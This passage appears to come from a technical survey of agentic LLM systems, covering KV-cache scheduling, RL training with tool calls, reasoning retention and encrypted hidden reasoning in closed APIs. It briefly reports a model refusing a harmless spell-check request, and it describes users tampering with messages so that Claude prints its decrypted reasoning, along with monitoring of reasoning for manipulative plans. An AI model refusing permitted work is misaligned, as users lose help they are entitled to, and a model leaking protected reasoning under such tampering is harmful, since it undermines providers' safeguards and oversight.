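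With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on two H200 GPUs, sessions finished 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast as under vLLM or InferCept, not counting the tools' own running time. There was no gain below about ten sessions. Much of the improvement came from changing the order of requests, which alone made the older systems roughly 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast under heavy load. When evicted caches were moved to ordinary memory instead of being deleted, the whole system was only 1.19 times as fast as vLLM.

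Hanchen Li, first author of *Continuum*, also worked on a later system that abandons predicting individual calls. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Idleness Is Relative* that agents alternate between busy phases of short calls, typically lasting about 20 seconds, and long waits for tests, people or other agents. A short call was followed by another short call 75 to 81% of the time.

Their system, MORI, computes an agent's idleness over its last five steps:

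idleness = time in tools / (time in tools + time generating)

MORI keeps the caches of the least idle agents on the GPU and those of the next group in ordinary memory. It drops the rest so that evicted caches don't push one another out of ordinary memory too. If an agent is ready to continue but there is no room for its cache, MORI can give it the place of another agent whose current tool call has lasted at least as long as the generation before it.

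The team replayed real coding sessions with three models, the largest of them Qwen3-235B. At the highest load, MORI produced on average 64% more output than the best of SGLang, Continuum and a third scheduler, all of which could also move caches to ordinary memory. It cut the 90th-percentile time to first token, which nine in ten requests stay below, by 72%. But with 20 agents and a small model, it was at most 1% ahead on two of the three workloads.

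### Losing part of a history instead of all of it

Systems that rank agents still tend to remove one agent's entire cache before they touch the next. *RR-EVICT* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a side effect of prefix caching. Each new request reads an agent's whole history, which marks all of it as recently used. When the agent pauses, its blocks therefore age together, and LRU removes them as a group.

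RR-Evict cycles through the idle agents, removing 1,024 tokens at a time from the end of each one's history. It doesn't require forecasts of tool durations, which Pan and colleagues consider unreliable or unavailable in practice. Suppose 20 agents have equally long histories, 5 of them are generating, and the cache has room for 14 histories. That leaves room for 9 of the 15 idle agents' histories. LRU keeps 9 whole and deletes 6, so 40% of returning agents have to recompute everything. RR-Evict keeps 60% of each idle agent's history, so every returning agent recomputes 40%. The average amount of work is the same, but under RR-Evict no agent has to recompute its whole history.

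This helps only within a certain range. For n agents, of which a fraction a is active, and a cache with room for m histories, the condition is

na < m < n

Below the range, the active agents' caches alone fill the memory, and above it no cache needs to be evicted. On recorded customer-service conversations, RR-Evict reduced the 99th-percentile time to first token by up to 75.4% compared with LRU. Part of that gain came from deleting finished agents' caches immediately. Compared with a version of LRU that also did this, the reduction was at most 46.9%. On coding tasks, the reductions against the two versions of LRU were almost equal, at 60.7% and 60.5%.

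Penelope, the system that Fan and colleagues published in November 2026, removes the opposite end of a history. A later token attends to more tokens before it and so costs more to recompute. For b missing tokens starting at position s, the cost is approximately

b · c_fixed + c_attn · (b · s + b(b + 1)/2)

where c_fixed covers the work that is the same for every token and c_attn the comparison with one earlier token. Evicting from the front frees the same memory and leaves a smaller s. With Qwen3-8B and 30% of the cache missing, a request to restore it ran 1.14 times as fast after an early eviction as after a late one at 8,000 tokens of context, and 2.93 times as fast at 128,000.

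A history often begins with instructions and tool definitions that other sessions share, so Penelope starts evicting entries after that part. Ordinary prefix matching would stop at the resulting gap and would not reuse the entries after it, so Penelope tracks the gap and recomputes only the missing entries. The later entries remain valid because the text before them has not changed.

Compared with SGLang, Penelope cut the mean time to first token by up to 60% and total session time by up to 37% with GPU memory alone. Adding ordinary memory as a second tier raised the maximum reductions to 76% and 60%. Penelope's position rule accounts for less of this improvement than the paper's argument suggests, because SGLang often frees a much larger piece of a history than it needs to. When Fan and colleagues freed only the necessary blocks, still from the end, the mean wait fell by 45%. Freeing them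 from the front instead brought the reduction to 63%. RR-Evict also works in small chunks, which may explain some of its gain.

### Whether tool durations are predictable enough

The case for predicting how long tool calls will take has grown stronger since InferCept. CacheWise performed about as well with its estimates as with the true durations. Jaiswal and colleagues fitted a separate predictor to each kind of tool. The one for web searches multiplies the number of queries by their usual duration, and the one for terminal commands starts from the waiting time that the model requested. Over 90% of predictions were within one second of the actual end, compared with fewer than half for TokenCake, an earlier system that averages past calls.

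TripleKV uses these predictions to copy a cache from the solid-state drive to ordinary memory shortly before the tool returns. It cut the 95th-percentile time to first token by up to 49% compared with a version of vLLM that fetches the cache only after the tool returns. Its latency was within 5% of that of a version given the exact durations.

*Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In public runs of a coding agent, fewer than 3% of calls took almost two thirds of all tool time. These calls were installations, builds, test suites and scripts the model had written, and their duration depended on the machine as much as on the command. On an idle machine, recorded commands finished about ten times as fast as in the original runs. The ranking of the long calls also showed no correlation between the two environments, which undermines CacheWise's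 assumption that order is easier to predict than duration.

The team tested the prediction methods of Continuum, CacheWise, TokenCake and InferCept on the same calls. When a call was 90% complete, the best predictor based on past calls had a median error of 80% of the call's length in estimating the remaining time. The team proposes reading the tool's progress while it runs instead. Their harness turns progress bars back on, counts finished tests or compiled files, and sends the count to the server without changing the text the model receives. With this method, the median error at the same point was under 10%.

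Both sets of results can be correct, because Jaiswal and colleagues count calls, most of which are short, while Liu and colleagues look at how waiting time is distributed across calls. A predictor can be accurate for 90% of calls but useless for the few that hold memory longest. TripleKV replayed recorded sessions, so its predictors were trained and tested under the same conditions. CacheWise drew its training and test sessions from the same group of users. Neither test shows what happens when the machines get busier.

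The effect of a wrong prediction also matters. In TripleKV, a mistake occupies some ordinary memory or leaves part of a transfer unfinished, because predictions never reserve GPU memory. Continuum does reserve GPU memory. Xia and colleagues found that it kept only 6 to 36% of caches through tool calls in one set of sessions, because the tools' past durations varied too much, and 1 to 2% in another set whose records lacked tool names. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the methods of CacheWise, TokenCake and InferCept kept nearly all caches. With GPU memory alone, this made the 90th-percentile wait up to a quarter longer than under LRU, but with ordinary memory as a second tier, the same methods shortened it by 15 to 18%.

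Durations are therefore predictable enough to fetch a cache in advance, or to keep one through a reliably short call. The evidence does not support reserving GPU memory through a long call based on a forecast made before the call starts. Live progress is a better guide where it exists, but the harness could usefully estimate the remaining work for only 20% of tool time, or 33% when the model was also told to make its commands and scripts report progress.

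Knowing exactly when each tool will return would improve only modestly on using live progress. In the same tests, a scheduler that knew every return time cut the 90th-percentile wait by a little over a quarter with GPU memory alone and by 23% with a second tier, compared with about 21% in both cases for one that used live progress. These gains apply only to the delay after a tool returns. Hiding the tool's running time requires other methods, such as starting tools early. In one set of sessions that spent most of their time waiting for tools, Penelope cut the mean time to first token by about 30% but the length of the whole session by only about 2%.

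## 2024 to 2025: training models to reason between tool calls

In 2023, models wrote little reasoning for a tool call to interrupt. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write long reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before answering. o1 could not call tools at launch. OpenAI then trained o3, released in April 2025, to search the web and run code while reasoning, so it could pause for a tool call and resume the same line of reasoning many times.

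Developers call this interleaved thinking, and the technology site MacStories credits Anthropic with pioneering it in Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer of open-weight models, defines it as alternating between reasoning and tool use "while carrying that reasoning forward between steps." So the model has to reason again after each tool result, with its earlier reasoning still in the context. Suppose a coding agent is looking for a bug in how a program handles dates. It reads a file, rules out time zones as the cause, and runs a test whose output doesn't mention time zones. If the harness then drops the earlier reasoning, the agent may well investigate time zones again.

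Models learn when to call a tool and how to interpret the result largely through reinforcement learning. Tool use complicates this training because part of each sequence is tool output, which the model did not generate.

### Leaving tool results out of the loss

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

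Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one of four attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the other three get 0, the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to use a search engine this way. They give each token a mask mₜ, which is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. For one attempt with advantage A, training maximizes

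J = (1 / Σₜ mₜ) · Σₜ mₜ · min( ρₜ · A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

ρₜ = π_new(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, π_old is the version of the model that generated the attempt, and π_new is the version being trained. The clip removes any benefit from moving a token's probability too far in one update. The full objective averages J over all attempts and subtracts a penalty, computed with the same mask, for drifting from the original model.

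Retrieved tokens remain in the context, so later tokens still depend on them. The mask only excludes them from the training loss, because the model did not choose them. Without it, a right answer would make the model more likely to generate the Wikipedia passages it had retrieved, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to. *Search-R1* retrieves three passages per query, which can be longer than everything the model writes. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, masks retrieved text in the same way.

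### Search-R1 and ReTool

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. As in TALM, generation stops at a delimiter, here the tag that closes a search query, and resumes after the software inserts the retrieved passages. If a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts an instruction to rethink. The model earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. The team trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on these and five other datasets.

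| Qwen2.5-7B, share of exact matches | HotpotQA | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.242 | 0.276 |
| One retrieval before answering | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| Search-R1 without the mask | 0.325 | 0.343 |
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.431 |

ReAct had reached 27.4% on HotpotQA by prompting a 540-billion-parameter model. The comparison with Search-R1 is loose, because Search-R1 trained on that dataset's questions and used a different search engine, but it gives some idea of how much training adds to prompting. The mask accounts for a large part of the gain. The figures with and without it come from the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, an older method that estimates the advantage with a second model. Training the same model with GRPO was faster at first, but the reward later collapsed, and the model averaged 0.350.

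In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a Python interpreter for competition mathematics. They first replaced the manual calculations in written solutions with code and its output, then fine-tuned the model on the results. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. After each code block, the software inserts the output or error message, which the loss excludes. The software keeps the KV cache while the code runs, so it then needs to process only the inserted text.

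On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the model trained with ReTool scored 67.0% after 400 training steps. Text-only reinforcement learning reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps, although it also began with fine-tuning on written solutions. The first stage of ReTool alone gave 40.9%, and the untrained model scored 26.7%. Average response length fell from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 during the reinforcement learning stage, as short programs replaced long written calculations. Interrupting generation to run code can therefore reduce the total amount of decoding.

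### When tool output upsets the training

Feng and colleagues taught their model the format before reinforcement learning began. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) skipped that stage, hoping for more varied strategies, but training over several turns became unstable. Training was smooth when the model had only one turn and no results were returned to it.

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool's output, which is unlike the text the model learned from. After reading it, the model generates more erratic tokens, including some to which it assigns very low probability. Those tokens become part of the context for the next turn, which makes the following ones even more erratic. In one attempt they traced, the text had turned to nonsense by the fourth turn. Masking the tool's output doesn't prevent this, because the erratic tokens are ones the model itself generated.

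Improbable tokens also produce large updates. For a sampled token c, the size of the gradient at the model's output is proportional to

ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²)

where P(j) is the probability of token j and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Take a model that gives one token 95% of the probability and spreads the rest thinly. If it samples that token, the square root is about 0.05. If it samples a token with a probability of 0.1% instead, the root is about 1.38, or 28 times as large. The ratio ρ can make matters worse. When A is negative, the minimum in the objective selects the unclipped term as ρ grows, so a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has its gradient multiplied by ten.

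SimpleTIR excludes an attempt from the training update if it contains a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete code block nor a final answer, often because it sampled the end token too early.

| Training method, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Several turns, no filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ρ | 26.3 | 75.0 |
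| Stop at a void turn but keep the attempt | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| SimpleTIR | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The filter clearly works in this setting. The table supports the explanation less well, because masking the improbable tokens should have helped more if they were the main problem. Xue and colleagues answer that the thresholds are hard to tune, and that each attempt gets a single reward for all its turns. If the fourth turn collapses, for example, training also penalizes the three good turns before it, and the model goes back to answering in a single turn. Dropping the whole attempt avoids that penalty, which may explain much of the benefit.

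### Retokenization drift

The objective also requires the exact tokens the model sampled, which an ordinary harness doesn't keep. The harness converts the tokens to text, finds the tool call in that text and stores a message. If the training software later converts the messages back to tokens, it may get different ones, because several token sequences can spell the same text.

vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the word "HAVING" as an example. A model may sample it as H and AVING, while the tokenizer splits the same word into HAV and ING. Training then adjusts the probability of HAV, a token the model never chose at that point.

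Tool calls add further token differences. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a model generates a call in compact JSON, without spaces. The parser turns it into a structured record, and at the next turn the chat template writes it out with a space after every comma and colon, which changes the tokens but not the meaning. Some parsers also repair invalid JSON, so the model never gets penalized for the error.

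Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's server can return the numerical IDs of the prompt and generated tokens along with the text. A developer sets return_token_ids in the request and stores the IDs for training. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." The software keeps one growing list of tokens for each attempt. It still converts the model's output to text to see which tool to run, but then discards that text and appends only the tokens of the tool's result. Building the loss mask takes no extra work, because the source of each piece is known when the software adds it.

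Training on one continuous sequence also saves computation. LMSYS says a typical software task takes 30 to 50 turns and estimates that training on each turn separately would take roughly ten times as much computation. The method requires a chat template that leaves all earlier tokens unchanged when a tool result is added. Hugging Face checked the templates of 19 model families, and 18 met this requirement.

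### Whether tools enlarge what a model can solve

ReTool and SimpleTIR show that tools raise scores. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) try to prove that tools also let a model solve problems it could not solve in text alone. Earlier work had argued that reinforcement learning on text can only raise the probability of solutions the model already had some chance of producing.

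Their first proof uses a function that returns a random string of m bits for each input, always the same string for the same input. A model that can call the function gets the string, while a model without it has to guess. For a solution y that contains the string,

p_text(y) = p_tool(y) · 2⁻ᵐ

With m = 30, guessing succeeds about once in a billion attempts. For any large enough m, there is a threshold ε that the solution meets with the tool but not without it.

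The second argument is about length, and it matters more in practice. Lin and Xu count a strategy as feasible within a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out with nonzero probability and the whole sequence, including the tool's input and output, fits in B. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as a program, but 100 million if the model writes out each check in ten tokens. A model with a tool can still answer in text, so it keeps every text strategy and gains those that are feasible only as programs.

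The proofs assume a deterministic tool. A Python interpreter is mostly deterministic, but a web search is not. Lin and Xu discuss other tools only informally. The assumption probably isn't essential, since the first proof works for any tool that returns something the model could not have guessed.

The claim that programs need only a constant number of tokens is more fragile. A library call can solve a system of 1,000 equations in one short line, but the matrix has a million entries. That line is enough if the entries are in a file, but if they're in the prompt, they exceed most token budgets with or without the tool. A program that prints a long output also uses up the budget, while its running time doesn't count. The theorem also compares strategies, not answers, so a text-only model that finds a clever shortcut may solve the same problem within the same budget.

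The weakest assumption is that a model can always solve a problem without its tools. Transformers give nearly every token some probability, so almost any text solution is possible. But Lin and Xu's first theorem requires a probability above ε, and they show only that text solutions keep a probability above zero. A model that calls the tool too often can give a good text solution a probability below ε. This happens in practice. In Xue and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 51.9% of MATH500 in plain text but only 18.0% when set up to use an interpreter. After training with the interpreter, it solved 88.4%. Whether a model achieves what the theory says is possible with a tool therefore depends on its training.

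Lin and Xu's own experiment is consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and compared it with the original model on 512 hard problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded. Only the tool-using model solved 15.4% of the problems, compared with 1.8% that only the original solved. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the tool-using model led by about nine percentage points. But only that model had received the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Lin and Xu contrast the result with earlier findings that models trained by reinforcement learning on text often solved fewer problems than the original model when both had many attempts.

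Lin and Xu also tried to make the model call Python earlier. An extra reward for early calls made training collapse, so they kept the original reward and instead adjusted the advantage of correct answers, raising it for early calls and lowering it for late ones. The first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change measurably.

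### Three policies for old reasoning

When a model reasons between tool calls, developers have to decide how long that reasoning stays in the context. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, discards it when the next message arrives. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface also drops it between requests. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) compares this to a detective who forgets the clues when he leaves the room.

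When the Chinese company DeepSeek added tools, it found that discarding the model's reasoning between tool calls was wasteful. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model had to reason through the entire problem again for each call. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning while tool results arrive and discards it only when the user sends a new message, though the calls and results stay. According to LMSYS, the default templates of Qwen3 and of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also discard reasoning at that point. vLLM's *Interleaved Thinking* lists two supported models, MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2.

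Discarding earlier reasoning at each new user message causes problems when a harness sends tool output as user messages. The Terminus harness returns terminal output this way, so the model loses its earlier reasoning after every result. DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off in such harnesses.

MiniMax-M2 works best when each request includes all of the model's earlier reasoning, including reasoning from before the latest user message. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, offers this as "preserved thinking." According to *Thinking Mode*, Z.ai's developer guide, it was at first on by default only in the company's coding service. Starting with GLM-5.4, it is on by default everywhere. DeepSeek made a similar change with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that each new user message had forced the model to reconstruct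 its problem-solving state "from scratch."

| Model | When it loses its reasoning |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | At the next message of any kind |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3, Kimi K2 | At the next user message |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Never if the conversation uses tools, otherwise at the next user message |
| MiniMax-M2 | Never, if the harness returns it |
| GLM-4.7 | Never in Z.ai's coding service, optional elsewhere |
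| GLM-5.4 | Never by default |

DeepSeek-V4's exception for ordinary chat has some support. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations without tools. Keeping the reasoning lowered average results in social role play, emotional support and charity fundraising, and raised them only in bargaining.

Training gives developers another reason to keep all of the reasoning. If a template deletes reasoning partway through an attempt, the tokens before and after the deletion no longer form a sequence that the model sampled, and the ratio ρ has no clear meaning. Hugging Face works around this by treating everything up to the last deletion as a prompt and training only on the rest, which may be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands.

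### What retention costs

The 50-step task from the discussion of caches starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step. Here, those 1,000 tokens are a 100-token call and a 900-token result, and the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each call. Each time reasoning is deleted, the server has to process all the tokens after it again.

| Policy | Context after 50 calls | Old tokens to reprocess during the task | Old tokens to reprocess at the next user message |
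|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after each call | 60,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Keep until the next user message | 85,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Keep throughout | 85,000 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the reasoning adds 25,000 tokens to the context. They take up 8.2 GB of cache for a model like Llama-3-70B, and the model has to attend to them at every later step, but the cache always stays valid. Coffey and Mital report 40 to 80% better cache utilization in OpenAI's internal tests with the interface that preserves reasoning, and Z.ai also promises more cache hits.

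Generating the reasoning takes longer than storing it. At 50 tokens per second, 25,000 tokens take more than eight minutes to generate, on top of the time the tools run. According to vLLM's guide, interleaved thinking increases both token use and latency. The choice of policy affects generation time only if a model regenerates reasoning it has lost.

### Whether models use what they keep

MiniMax published the most striking figures in favor of retention, from running MiniMax-M2 with and without its earlier reasoning.

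| Benchmark | Task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in software | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Assistant tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 |

OpenAI's figure is smaller. Coffey and Mital write that GPT-5 scores 5% better on TAU-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, through the interface that preserves reasoning than through Chat Completions. That interface encrypts the reasoning so that developers can't read it.

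Both results come from companies that sell the models and were urging developers to change how they call them. MiniMax gives no details of the runs. It also designed M2 to have its earlier reasoning returned to it, so the test may partly measure how badly a model copes with a context unlike those it was trained on. The test doesn't show that a model trained to work without its old reasoning would do worse.

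Evidence from outside these companies is more modest. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), keeping the reasoning improved Qwen3 models by about 2 to 5% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separates the effects of writing reasoning and keeping it, in tasks where an agent must track a changing state. Agents that reasoned at every turn made few errors even when the harness deleted each turn's reasoning before the next. Keeping earlier reasoning mattered mainly when the model had to act without fresh reasoning. So most of the benefit of interleaved thinking may come from reasoning about each new result, which all three policies allow.

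Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, went further and deleted most of the agent's reasoning. After each step, a small model scores every paragraph of new reasoning by how predictable its tokens are. The harness then removes the most predictable 80% of the paragraphs and keeps all the calls and results. On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, while input tokens fell by 25.5% and output tokens by 14.4%. The rise in reward is too small to mean much, but the deletions did not lower it, and the agent did not write more to replace the missing reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's account of R1, although Wang and colleagues kept the least predictable fifth of the paragraphs, which may hold most of what matters.

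They also examined when deleting reasoning does harm. The risk that the agent would later derive a conclusion again, replan or reason at greater length was 67.3% if the conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and 36.2% if it was also in code, a file or a tool's output. In one controlled test, clearing the reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code left the final score unchanged. In another, deleting the most recent reasoning lowered the score.

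This would fit MiniMax's uneven results. Without its reasoning, M2 lost only 2.2 points on coding, where an agent's conclusions end up in the files it edits. It lost 23 points on customer service, where much of the plan may exist only in the reasoning. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) instead attributes sensitivity to deletion to the model. The two explanations are compatible, and either one makes it hard to justify a single retention policy for all models and tasks. Returning all the old reasoning is the safer default for a model trained to use it. If a harness needs to save tokens, it can start by deleting reasoning whose conclusions are already in a file.

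## From 2025: closed models and reasoning the developer cannot see

With an open-weight model, a harness can store the reasoning as text and return it with each tool result. Providers of closed models, which run only on their owners' servers, withhold that text. Most tools run on the developer's machine, and generation stops partway through the reasoning until the result arrives. The provider then has to restore reasoning that it never showed the developer.

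Providers have become stricter about showing developers a model's reasoning. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, but for the Claude 4 models it returned only a summary, written by a different model. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, describes a text field that is empty by default for the Claude 5 models, so developers have to request the summary. OpenAI and Google also offer summaries at most.

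A model processes hidden reasoning as ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The model samples a control token that opens an "analysis" channel, and a parser sends the text that follows to a separate stream. The model can continue its reasoning after a tool call only if that text is in its context again.

### Two ways to carry hidden reasoning

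OpenAI's Responses API, launched in March 2025, offers two methods. In the first, OpenAI's servers store the conversation, including the reasoning, and give each response an ID. After running a tool, the harness sends the result with that ID in the `previous_response_id` field, and the server loads everything that came before.

The second method is for developers who don't want OpenAI to store their conversations. OpenAI returns a reasoning item that contains the encrypted reasoning. The harness cannot read the reasoning, but it saves the item and sends it back with the rest of the conversation.

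Anthropic's Messages API works only in the second way. Each response can contain thinking blocks, and each block has a signature field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. For a question about the weather in Paris, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The developer sends the question and the tool definition.
2. Claude reasons and generates a call. The response contains a thinking block, then a tool_use block.
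3. The harness runs the function. It sends back the question, both blocks unchanged, and a tool_result block with "20°C, sunny".
4. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the context. Claude continues the same turn and answers.

If the developer writes something into the block's empty text field, the server ignores it.

Google calls its encrypted copies of the reasoning thought signatures. In its older interface, generateContent, reasoning is not a separate item, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the signature as metadata on other parts, such as a function call. The newer interface gives reasoning a separate item. Google's *Interactions API* has recommended this interface for all new projects since June 2026 and lists Gemini 4 Argon among its models. By default, Google stores the conversation for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the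 free tier. A developer continues the conversation by sending its ID, which restores only the history, so the developer has to send the tool definitions and system instructions again each time.

The three current interfaces use different names for the same sequence of items:

| Item | OpenAI Responses API | Anthropic Messages API | Google Interactions API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | message | text | user_input |
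| Hidden reasoning | reasoning | thinking | thought |
| Tool call | function_call | tool_use | function_call |
| Result from the harness | function_call_output | tool_result | function_result |
| Answer | message | text | model_output |

The model may reason again after the result. It may also write a note to the user before the call. In a weather example from Coffey and Mital, the model reasons, writes the note, and then makes the call. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface puts the note and the call in a single message, so a developer can't tell which came first.

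Like DeepSeek and Z.ai, these companies have moved toward keeping reasoning for longer. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 use only the current turn's reasoning by default, while the GPT-5.6 models also use reasoning from earlier turns. Claude models have kept reasoning from earlier turns since Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* announces the same behavior for that model.

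### What happens when an item is missing or altered

Google's older interface has the strictest rule about missing items. In an example from Google's *Thought signatures*, a user asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and book a taxi two hours before departure if the flight is delayed. The first response contains a call to check_flight with signature A. The harness sends back the call, the signature and the result, which shows that the flight is delayed and departs at 12 PM. Gemini then calls book_taxi for 10 AM, with signature B. The third request must include both signatures. If either is missing, the service rejects the request with error 400 and identifies the call that lacks its signature.

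When Gemini makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature, and the harness has to return all the calls before all the results. Google checks signatures only in the current turn, and it publishes two dummy signatures that skip the check for developers who bring in a conversation from another model. The check therefore catches accidental losses but can't ensure that the original reasoning is present. Google wrote these rules for Gemini 3 and doesn't mention Gemini 4 in them.

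Signatures can be lost by accident. In a forum post titled *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reports that Google's own agent software appeared to strip the signature when it saved a session to a database. The first tool call after reloading the session failed.

LiteLLM is a program that gives developers one interface to many providers. Its guide *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes a similar failure with Claude. Many applications use OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which has no field for thinking blocks, so they send back the tool result without the blocks and get error 400. LiteLLM can avoid the error by turning reasoning off for that turn.

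Current Claude models determine when to reason, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a looser check for this mode, which accepts past turns without thinking blocks. Anthropic still tells developers to return the blocks during tool use, but if they forget, the model may now lose its reasoning without any error, which is harder to find than a rejected request.

In long tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI also labels each message from the model as either commentary or a final answer. If the harness drops this label, the model's note before a tool call can be mistaken for the final answer, and the task stops early.

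In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began to check whether the text before a piece of reasoning had changed. Anthropic applies its check to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

| Change between requests | GPT-6.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an earlier tool result | Drops the reasoning after it | Returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has selected that option |
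| Deleting a whole earlier message | Keeps the reasoning | Same as for rewriting |
| Moving to a less capable model | Drops the reasoning | Drops the reasoning |
| Moving to an unrelated account | Drops the reasoning | Drops the reasoning |

Both services list the dropped items in a field called input_transformations. With Claude, the loss from switching models can be temporary. In Anthropic's example, a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, which can't read Fable's blocks. If the harness keeps sending those blocks, Fable can use them again when the conversation returns to it.

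### Why providers hide reasoning

Coffey and Mital give three risks of showing the raw reasoning: it may contain hallucinations, it may contain harmful content that the model would leave out of its answer, and it exposes OpenAI to competition. They add an argument that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made when the company released o1-preview. If the reasoning is honest and readable, OpenAI can search it for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning acceptable to readers. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to see, so the company hides it.

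The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train a model's reasoning to look good, and a fair reason to keep the reasoning out of a consumer product. It is a weaker reason to withhold the reasoning from a developer who is trying to find out why an agent deleted a file. The possibility that the reasoning contains hallucinations is no better a reason, since the visible answers can contain them too.

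Competition best explains the rules of 2026. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, works better with the reasoning than with the answers alone. OpenAI describes its removal of reasoning items as a safeguard against distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company added its own check because a user who altered the messages before a thinking block could cause Claude to print the decrypted reasoning. Anthropic reports that distillers do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. It also argues that models trained this way gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

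Encryption alone evidently didn't keep the reasoning secret. Ronacher mentions a paper from the summer of 2026 that showed how to extract it from closed models. Defenses against extraction can affect people who aren't attempting it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused to check the spelling of Ronacher's post on the subject, so he used Kimi.

### What developers lose

A developer can't inspect the text that led to a tool call. A summary helps, but a second model writes it, and Claude never receives it. Several current Claude models may also refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer. The developer still pays the output price for all the hidden tokens, and pays for them again as input when they stay in the context.

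This makes it hard to remove private data from a stored conversation. If a tool result contained a password, for example, the model may have repeated it in its reasoning, and the developer cannot check. Anthropic advises deleting every thinking block after the point where the private data first appeared.

Encryption also limits how a harness can save tokens. Wang and colleagues deleted the most predictable paragraphs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning, but a developer can't do that with reasoning they can't read. Other common techniques, such as summarizing old turns, inserting reminders and replacing the set of tools, change earlier text, which can now trigger an error. Anthropic offers its own versions of some of these, including a service that summarizes old turns. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, says that a summary plus a new user message always passes Claude's check.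 A request that also keeps some recent turns after the summary may fail it.

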